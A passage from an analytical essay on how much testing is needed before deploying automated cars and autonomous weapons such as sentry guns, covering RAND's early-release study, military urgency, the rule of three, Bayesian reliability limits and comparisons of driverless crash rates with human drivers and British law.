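The most serious objection to demanding more proof is that delay can also kill people. The best-known attempt to measure this harm is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared a policy that allows automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. All of these policies require the cars to be safer than the average human driver; whether that should be required is a separate question.

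Their model calculates road deaths year by year, with and without automated cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list its inputs, which the user chooses. They include the growth in miles driven, the safety trend of ordinary cars, the speed at which automated cars spread, the extra travel they encourage, and their safety at first and later. The researchers ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

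| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035 because they learn from wide use. But much of the gap between the two totals must come from the head start in sales, because by 2040 the cars are nearly perfect in both scenarios, and those released early have been replacing human drivers for twenty years.

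Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in every scenario in the long term, sometimes by more than half a million. Waiting came close to matching early release only when the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

These results are strong, but they depend on the inputs, and the model does not predict how fast cars will spread or improve. The early policy also assumes that cars are 10% safer than human drivers when introduced, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached such a level. The study therefore addresses how safe cars must be much more than how sure regulators must be of that safety. Suppose a regulator thinks a car is 80% likely to be 10% safer than human drivers and 20% likely to be 50% more dangerous. Putting it on the road would raise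 expected deaths per mile by 2%, before counting the effects of anything learned later.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, criticise the 10% rule for a similar reason. They doubt that the first several years of operation would produce conclusive evidence of fewer deaths. They also object that early release may expose today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of future ones, and ask how far planners should discount benefits that may never arrive. A planner who gives the technology only an even chance of maturing should count half of the promised later benefit. In 2018 a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after far fewer miles of testing than human drivers average per death.

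Kalra thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend releasing automated vehicles at the first sign of an advantage, and warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. When the study came out, her husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed the connection and stated that it had no influence on the work.

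The study gives a good reason not to hold cars to near-perfection, but its reasoning applies less well to weapons. Human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016, so self-driving cars that are even slightly safer could save many lives, and engineers can learn from a large number of minor crashes. A peacetime border post has no comparable daily toll for an autonomous sentry to reduce, and the sentry's operators would have to learn from incidents in which it had shot people.

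### Urgency in war

The military argument against delay is that a soldier may die because a useful weapon was still in trials, and that an army that fields new weapons late may lose to one that doesn't. In its January 2026 artificial intelligence strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

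The memo applies the same judgement about risk to everything from office software to swarms of attack drones, which amounts to assuming that B is large compared with L in every case. That is probably right for a program that sorts maintenance records, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, but someone would have to show that it holds for a drone that picks its own targets.

Defence against drones is a better case for haste, because the threat changes quickly and the intended target has nobody on board. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The defence secretary reissued the counter-drone guidance in November, and Vincent described its aim as reforming lengthy approval processes (2026,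 *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The possible harm still depends on where the weapon is used. A gun that fires at drones over an empty desert can do little harm by mistake, but beside an airport it could hit a passenger aircraft.

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, argues that when a nation is fighting for its survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. In 2011 American forces made an urgent request that led to the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting. It first flew in 2013, but the navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, eight years after the request. Even after that long process, the aircraft was not reliable. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the navy decided to give it up.

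He nevertheless wants the Pentagon to keep and modernise testing. He warns that gutting it could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using the new systems at all. The Switchblade example supports his view, since B exists only if the weapon works, and an untested weapon may fail the soldiers it was rushed out to protect. An article in War on the Rocks (2025), a website on defence and strategy, similarly argued that faster fielding requires faster test results. A later article there welcomed the removal of old barriers but questioned whether the Pentagon could evaluate systems before deploying them.

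Regan and Davidovic go further and treat testing as a moral duty that begins before any war. They draw on *jus ante bellum*, the branch of just war theory about how a state may prepare to fight. They argue that a state has a right to arm itself to protect its people, but that it must first test an AI weapon rigorously and review whether it can comply with international law. It must also develop the weapon in a way that doesn't frighten other states into fielding their own untested.

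The second duty rests on the security dilemma, in which one state arms and others feel less safe and arm in turn. Regan and Davidovic think AI makes this worse because outsiders cannot see what software a drone runs, and estimates of a rival's abilities soon go out of date. If governments also believe that the faster machine wins, they have a reason to deploy before they are ready. Regan and Davidovic therefore advise governments not to speak of an "AI arms race", a phrase the January memo uses.

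Adding this effect to the decision model can reverse the answer. Suppose that one army's haste makes a rival 5 percentage points more likely to field an untested weapon, which would on average do harm equal to 100 times B. The expected harm from haste is then five times B even if the first army's own weapon works perfectly, so no amount of confidence in that weapon would justify haste.

The five points are invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. If the rival would have cut its testing anyway, there is no extra harm. Secrecy also weakens the argument somewhat, because a rival can't easily tell how carefully anyone tested the software without seeing it. Regan and Davidovic suggest that states publish their testing procedures without revealing technical details, which might reassure a rival that is open to reassurance. Their reply to the argument from urgency is plausible, but it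 relies more on a theory of how states react than on evidence that any state has skipped tests for this reason.

### When early use is right

The choice is usually between deploying now and testing first, so the model needs a term for delay. Suppose a perfect test would reveal whether the machine is safe, but waiting for it forfeits a fraction d of the benefit. Testing first then yields (1 − p) × (1 − d) × B on average. Deploying now is better only if p is below

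dB/(dB + L)

The limit is the same as before if waiting loses the whole benefit (d = 1), but much stricter if waiting loses only a little of it. Real tests miss some faults, so they are less worth waiting for and the limit is somewhat higher.

Suppose a platoon has a sentry with a 20% chance of being unsafe and expects an attack within a week. All the civilians nearby have left. The commander estimates that a safe sentry would save ten soldiers and an unsafe one would cause two more deaths than it prevented. A two-month test would end after the attack, so d is 1 and the limit is 10/12, or 83%. The 20% chance is well below that limit, so the platoon should switch the sentry on.

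The same sentry might instead serve for ten years beside a village on a quiet border. A safe one would save one soldier, and an unsafe one would lead to ten deaths. Waiting for the same two-month test would lose less than 2% of the benefit, so skipping it is justified only if the chance that the sentry is unsafe is below about 0.2%. With a 20% chance of being unsafe, the sentry should stay off until the test is done.

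The length of the wait matters just as much for cars. In RAND's scenarios, holding the cars back for twenty years saves 47% fewer lives than releasing them early. A six-month delay to gather more evidence would lose far fewer lives, so the study does not show that a regulator would be wrong to ask for one.

Early use is also easier to justify if the deployer can limit the loss. Regan and Davidovic recommend deploying AI weapons gradually, with only some functions switched on at first. A company that releases 100 taxis instead of 10,000 reduces the immediate benefit and the possible loss by about the same proportion, but what it learns from those 100 can protect the passengers of the other 9,900. A small first stage offers much less protection when a weapon's first mistake could start a war.

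## How much testing shows that a rare error is rare enough

Even if the village sentry shot no harmless people in its two-month test, that would not prove it perfect. If a harmless person approaches once every ten hours, the sentry meets only about 144 of them in two months. A sentry that shoots one harmless person in 50 would still have about a 5% chance of shooting none of them, so a clean result would barely count as evidence against that error rate. A short calculation shows how many trials are needed to support a claim that an error is rare.

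### The rule of three

Suppose a sentry shoots each harmless person it meets with probability p, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that any one person passes safely is 1 − p, so the chance of n encounters without a wrongful engagement is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves

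(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when colleagues report an operation with no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 keyhole operations without a death can rule out only death rates above 1%.

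The same reasoning works after a few failures. Let m be the expected number of failures, n × p. For rare errors, the chance of no failures is e⁻ᵐ and the chance of exactly one is m × e⁻ᵐ. If the sentry has shot one harmless person, the limit is the rate at which at most one failure would happen 5% of the time, so (1 + m) × e⁻ᵐ = 0.05. This gives m ≈ 4.7, so the limit is 4.7/n. After two failures, the limit is 6.3/n.

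Turning these formulas round gives the length of trial that a tolerable rate requires. The last column shows how often a good sentry, with a true error rate a tenth of the tolerable one, would pass:

| Wrongful engagements allowed in the trial | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 | Encounters needed for 1 in a million | Chance that the good sentry passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3 million | 74% |
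| 1 | 47,000 | 4.7 million | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6.3 million | 97% |

An error rate of one in 10,000 is a lenient standard, since it would let the army's 125 sentries shoot ten harmless people a year. Testing for even that rate requires 30,000 encounters with harmless people, which would take a single sentry on a quiet fence more than 37 years and all 125 together less than four months. If the army accepts only one wrongful death every ten years, it needs a rate of one in a million. To show that, the whole fleet would have to go through 3 million encounters, or 30 years, without shooting anyone by mistake. Testers can go faster by disarming the gun and sending volunteers past it, but at one volunteer a minute, day and night, that many encounters would still take nearly six years.

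Testers who insist on a perfect record will reject about a quarter of good sentries, so a longer trial that allows a failure or two is often worthwhile. They have to choose the number of allowed failures before the trial starts, because extending it after a failure gives the sentry another chance to pass. Suppose a manufacturer plans a trial of 30,000 encounters with no failures allowed, but extends it to 47,000 after one failure and to 63,000 after a second. A sentry that fails at exactly the tolerable rate then has about a 9% chance of passing, instead of the 5% it would have if the number were fixed in advance.

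Adding up separate limits causes the opposite mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that probabilities from the rule of three are pessimistic, and that combining them makes the result more so. If testers look for three kinds of wrongful engagement and see none in 30,000 encounters, each kind has a limit of one in 10,000, and the three limits add up to three in 10,000. But the sentry made none of the three errors in those 30,000 encounters, so the limit for all three kinds together is also one in 10,000.

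Raising the confidence level requires much less extra testing than lowering the tolerable error rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence replaces the 3 in the formula with 6.9, so the trial becomes 2.3 times as long. Dividing the tolerable rate by 100 makes the trial 100 times as long. When more severe harm calls for both changes, the lower rate accounts for nearly all the extra testing.

"95% confidence" means that a machine whose error rate is right at the tolerable limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the machine is safe. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 sentry designs have a tenth of the tolerable error rate and the other 200 are just over the limit. If passing requires 30,000 encounters without an error, about 592 of the good designs and 10 of the bad ones would pass, so a design that passes has a 1.7% chance of being unsafe. If only 100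 of the 1,000 designs were good, 74 good and 45 bad ones would pass, and the chance would be 38%. An official deciding whether to deploy a design needs to know this chance, which depends on the share of good designs as well as on the test result.

### Cars and aircraft

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated this and two harder cases, with the time each would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour:

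| Event counted | To show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event happens | To estimate the car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | To show a rate 20% better than that of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
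| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Estimating a rate takes longer than setting an upper limit on it because testers have to see enough failures for chance variation to average out. To estimate a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, they would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the rate for human drivers.

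Kalra and Paddock found that if a car really does reduce deaths by 20%, 5 billion miles of driving would give only an even chance of proving it. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. If the car reduces deaths by only 5%, the distance grows to 215 billion miles, because halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed.

A car is likely to pass the shortest test, 275 million miles without a death, only if it is far safer than it needs to be. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, a car 20% safer has a 9% chance, and a car ten times safer has a 74% chance.

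Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a system-safety mailing list in 2025, because nobody needs to stop at 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use, not whether a car already in mass use has proved safe. Jones's arithmetic is right, and Waymo's driverless cars have already covered roughly 275 million miles. But a fleet that size can't gather the evidence without exposing the public to the risk being measured.

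Aircraft systems have to meet a far stricter limit. To show that a failure happens no more than once in a billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. One machine running continuously would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand machines would take about 340 years.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the lowest rates

Engineers knew about this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

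Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

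The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found far more shared failures than there would be if the failures were independent. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system fails rarely enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, which is far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Engineers could test for a century and probably never see a shared failure.

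Neural networks have the same weakness. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found that the errors of image classifiers trained with different data and designs still had a correlation close to 0.6. A second camera system that checks the first may therefore miss many of the same shepherds.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a belief about the error rate and updates it with evidence. They found that someone who knows nothing about a program and then watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. More generally, the chance of it running a further s hours without a failure is t/(t + s).

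This formula can be applied to encounters instead of hours. The army's 125 sentries together meet 100,000 harmless people in their first year. After a clean trial of 30,000 encounters, the formula gives a chance of 30,000/130,000, or 23%, that the sentries shoot none of these people.

An engineer with no prior knowledge of a system would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure to give it a 50% chance of running for another billion without failure. An engineer who wants the same odds for a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must be almost as confident in the system before the test as after it. Debugging also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military-style command and control system whose testers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between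 failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

A limit of one failure in a billion hours is still a sensible goal. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can demonstrate such a low failure rate before the aircraft fly.

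Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what can be proved about software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. They also suggested that regulators could openly accept a less strict requirement at the start of a system's life, which would make the decision a political one about acceptable risk. This is more honest than approving a weapon as if it met a limit of one error in 10 million hours when it has been tested for only a few thousand hours.

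### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a machine before they test it, and using that knowledge can shorten the test. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full prior distribution, which describes how likely every possible error rate is. Nobody knows a new machine in that much detail, so analysts often pick a convenient curve. When a test produces few or no failures, that curve can largely determine the answer. Even curves meant to express ignorance differ. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a common default called the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near zero than a flat prior does.

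Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks engineers for much less. It has four steps:

1. The engineers set a goal stricter than the rate they have to prove, and state how confident they are, before road testing, that the car meets it. In the main example they have to prove that the car kills no more often than human drivers. Their goal is a hundredth of that rate, and they are 90% confident of having reached it.
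2. They state a lowest possible rate, since a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software. The example uses one death in 10¹⁵ miles.
3. Many prior distributions fit these statements. The analyst picks the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. If nobody has died, the worst case is that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only just worse than human drivers. A car barely over the limit is the hardest kind of bad car to detect.
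4. Bayes' theorem combines this worst case with the test result.

With c for the prior confidence, the confidence after n clean miles is

cG / (cG + (1 − c)H)

where G is the chance that a car exactly at the goal drives n miles without a death, and H is the same chance for a car at the human rate. After 69 million miles, G is about 99% and H about 47%. With c at 90%, the result is 95%, so 69 million miles are enough instead of 275 million.

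If the engineers are only 10% confident at the start, they need 476 million miles. The same formula works for a sentry that has to prove one error in 10,000 encounters and has a goal of one in a million:

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Clean sentry encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |

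If the engineers start out 50% confident that the error is rare enough, the method needs about as much testing as the rule of three. If they start out 95% confident, it needs none, because they already have the required confidence. So the method reduces testing only to the extent that the engineers have other good evidence. For less demanding jobs, the test can be short. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If such a vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles and its engineers are 90% sure that it fails only a tenth as often, it needs fewer than 1,000 test miles without a failure.

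Prior confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can check by conventional methods. It could also come from the record of similar machines, but a short record supports little confidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no other information should give the next attempt an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row, and each must be a machine that long use has shown to have a low error rate. Armed sentries have little such history, because the ones the ICRC described needed a person's permission to fire.

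A failure increases the required testing much more under the conservative method than under the rule of three. Suppose the company has to prove a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a bit over a third of the human rate. With 90% prior confidence, the conservative method requires about 186 million miles without a death and 3.88 billion after one death, about 21 times as many. The classical requirement rises only from 727 million to 1.15 billion.

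The jump comes from the lowest death rate assumed to be possible. After a death, the worst case changes from a good car only just meeting its goal to a good car almost never killing anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that this car is a bad one. The result is therefore sensitive to a number that engineers might choose without much thought. Setting the lowest possible rate at one death in 10¹¹ miles instead of 10¹⁵ reduces the requirement after one death from 3.88 billion miles to about 1.65 billion.

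The calculation also assumes that the company finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck and keeps its prior belief. A regulator might reasonably doubt that belief after a death and would then ask for even more miles. The method also can't prove a rate lower than the goal, however many miles pass without a death, because the engineers stated no belief about lower rates.

Some statisticians object to building any pessimism into the numbers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in a later decision. Zhao and colleagues show that this can happen with their own method, since the worst-case assumption for one question gives overly optimistic results when used for another. The prior in step 3 assumes that an unsafe car is only slightly worse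 than human drivers. That is cautious for judging whether the car is unsafe, but would be reckless for estimating how many people an unsafe car would kill. An official weighing benefit against loss needs both figures, and analysts should work out each one separately.

### What the calculations assume

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of error. Suppose testers send 300 volunteers past a sentry 100 times each, for a total of 30,000 encounters. If the sentry's mistakes depend mainly on a person's build, gait and clothes, the trial is closer to 300 independent tests, and the limit on the share of people it would shoot is one in 100 rather than one in 10,000. Tests of driverless cars have the same problem because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. Gottschalk and colleagues count a frame as new information only after the car has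 moved between one and ten metres.

The software also has to stay the same. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021) that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. As a partial solution, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, unchanging backup system may keep the overall accident rate roughly constant while the learned software changes.

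Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to a company that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and wants to prove that its car meets the human rate in another. If the company is 99% sure beforehand that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs about 19 million more miles there. If it is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because it no longer has a direct 90% belief about how the car performs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with a looser target, in which 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

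Finally, someone has to recognise every failure. When testing a disarmed sentry, testers have to know whether each person it would have shot was playing an attacker or a shepherd. For car cameras, people have to label the images by hand. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that directly proving that a car's perception is better than a human's on German roads would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. Simulation makes the trials easier to run, but as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, the main doubt is then whether the simulator and its way of judging the results can be trusted.

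Strigini accepts that these assumptions are usually false, but thinks the calculation is still useful because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic. The rule of three is therefore best used to find the minimum amount of testing needed. A manufacturer that has tested a sentry in 5,000 encounters cannot have shown by testing alone that it errs in fewer than one in a million encounters, however good the trial was.

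### Counting minor incidents instead of deaths

Testers can learn faster by counting events more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Bishop argued for counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that counting injuries instead of deaths on German roads cuts the data needed about a hundredfold.

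This works if the machine's crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers. In the American figures, one person dies for roughly every 174 reported crashes. If a driverless car crashes half as often but its crashes are three times as deadly, it kills 50% more people per mile, even though it looks twice as safe by crash rate. The share of crashes that kill could well differ, because people often crash when they are drunk or distracted, whereas a driverless car may brake perfectly in traffic but fail to detect a pedestrian when driving at full speed on a dark road. Crash counts for human drivers are also unreliable. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about 60% of crashes go unreported, so a driverless car that logs every bump may look worse than it is.

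Another common proxy is the rate of disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Some disengagements are near-misses, and engineers learn a lot from them. But Zhao and colleagues consider the rate a poor and potentially dangerous measure of safety. Drivers take over needlessly when they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable, and they miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. A company that wants a better figure can tell its drivers to intervene less. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and notice less. The number of shots that a soldier cancels on a supervised sentry gun has the same flaw, because it falls both when the gun gets better and when the soldier stops paying attention.

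Extrapolating a falling rate of disengagements is also risky, because one bad update can make a car much more dangerous, and the trend will not reflect it until the failures start.

Near-misses can mislead even when testers measure them perfectly. To shoot only one harmless person in a million, the sentry with the ordinary camera needed a firing threshold of about 4.75. Testers might count every harmless person who scores above 3 as a near-miss and use the bell curve to estimate how many would score above 4.75. In 30,000 encounters, they would expect about 40 near-misses. If one harmless person in 10,000 carries a long tool that raises their average score to 3, the expected number of near-misses rises only to 42, an increase too small to distinguish from chance variation. But the sentry then shoots harmless people at five times the tolerable rate.

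Minor incidents are therefore a good guide to severe ones when both have the same cause. A car that brakes late may bruise a pedestrian on a slow street and kill one on a fast road, so counting the bruises helps predict the deaths. Most of the sentry's near-misses come from ordinary variation in the scores, but most of its wrongful shots are caused by the tools people carry. Testers would find this problem only if they already suspected it and looked separately at people who carry tools.

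## Comparing a machine with human operators on the road

Even a well-measured error rate needs a standard to judge it by. An obvious one is a human baseline, the measured performance of people doing the same task in the same conditions. Researchers have made this comparison most fully for driving, because police have recorded human crashes for decades and driverless taxis now have a long record of their own. Comparing crashes per mile for the two groups requires an analyst to make several choices, and a mismatch in one of them can reverse the result.

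### What to count

One choice is whether to count all crashes, only those that injure someone, or only those that kill someone. Deaths matter most but are rare, and small crashes can be a poor guide to them. Measures in between, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can also mislead, because a taxi company may tow a scratched car when a broken sensor stops it from driving itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 American crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless cars' serious crashes as of human drivers'. When only tows of the other vehicle counted, the ratio fell to 0.34.

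The threshold for reporting a crash has an even larger effect. Until June 2025, American companies had to tell the federal regulator about almost any contact, while the data on human drivers come mainly from police reports. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied the effect of this difference for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Between 2021 and 2024, cars operated by Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, had 372 reportable contacts in about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is 7.4 per million miles, over 80% more than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 64 of them to the police. Those 64 amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below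 the human rate.

Crash rates can also count either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. A fleet with 2.5 crashed cars per million miles would look 32% worse than human drivers if compared with the 1.9 figure, though it is 24% better.

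Human crash rates also vary widely by location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets that its taxis use, and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with a rate of 4 would have 40% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but about twice as many as those in Phoenix. If a fleet exactly as safe as local drivers did 90% of its driving in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco, it would look 44% safer than a human average that gave the two cities equal weight.

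Finally, an analyst can count every crash or only those the machine caused. Suppose that per million miles, human drivers cause one crash and are hit by someone else once. Over the same distance, a driverless car causes only 0.2 crashes, but it brakes so abruptly that others hit it 2.2 times. It causes 80% fewer crashes than human drivers but is involved in 20% more. The drivers who hit it may be legally at fault, but they would not have crashed if it had braked normally. Counting every crash includes the ones its braking led to, and the analyst doesn't have to decide who was to blame.

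Counting only the crashes a machine caused but all the crashes of human drivers would be worse still. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were or may have been the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. Comparing those 10 with all human crashes would raise the apparent reduction from 68% to 95%.

### Three human drivers

Suppose a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car going 30 miles per hour. An attentive driver who brakes hard after 0.9 seconds stops just in time. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds hits the child before braking at all. A driverless car that takes 1.2 seconds to brake hits the child at about 17 miles per hour. It does better than the distracted driver and worse than the attentive one, so whether it passes a comparison with human drivers depends on which driver sets the standard.

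The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure, because crash and mileage records cover everyone, including people who are drunk, tired or texting. A machine that beats this average makes the roads safer if it replaces a typical mix of drivers, but it may still be more dangerous than a sober adult. Suppose human drivers have 400 crashes in 100 million miles, and impaired drivers account for 120 of those crashes and 5 million of those miles. The overall average is 4 crashes per million miles, but unimpaired drivers have about 2.9. A driverless car with 3.2 would be 20% safer than the average but 9% more dangerous than the unimpaired drivers, so it would raise the risk for a passenger who would otherwise have driven home sober.

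A "careful and competent" driver is a stricter standard, since it leaves out people who can drive well but are not doing so. Britain has written it into law, but it is hard to measure. Although police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, nobody records how many miles drunk people drive without crashing.

Engineers can avoid that problem by modelling a driver who is always attentive. Waymo uses a model it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", and compares how its software and the model respond to the same dangerous situation. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping contains a similar model of a competent and careful driver, according to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. This baseline is demanding because even careful drivers sometimes look away.

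Simulation covers only the situations that engineers put into the simulator. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver involved. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

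### The British standard

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's transport secretary must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that courts and police already used "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human driving.

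*Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation on draft principles published in June, proposed requiring automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The government decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one and because a planned UN regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same wording. It also feared that asking for more would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. The public was divided when an earlier government proposed the same level, with 56% of respondents agreeing and 39% disagreeing. Some of those who disagreed wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that machines could meet this one.

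Most of the ten draft principles describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, suit its driving to the weather and take particular care around people such as children and cyclists. It should also operate only in the places and conditions for which it has approval. Another principle is that any human data used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A company could not meet that principle just by showing that its taxis crash less than the average driver in Arizona.

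The draft contains no numerical target, such as 50% fewer collisions than human drivers. For some years, British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, and collision figures arrive only after it is on the road. Police records are also unreliable in some regions. These are good reasons to omit a target, and the rule of three leads to much the same conclusion. But without one, the government has to assume that a fleet of vehicles that behave carefully in tests will be as safe as careful people. Such an assumption may be fair for human drivers, whose bad habits usually show. A machine could drive impeccably for a week of tests and still fail to detect one pedestrian in a million, so much of the evidence of safety has to come from the yearly review of the fleet's actual record, which the Act also requires.

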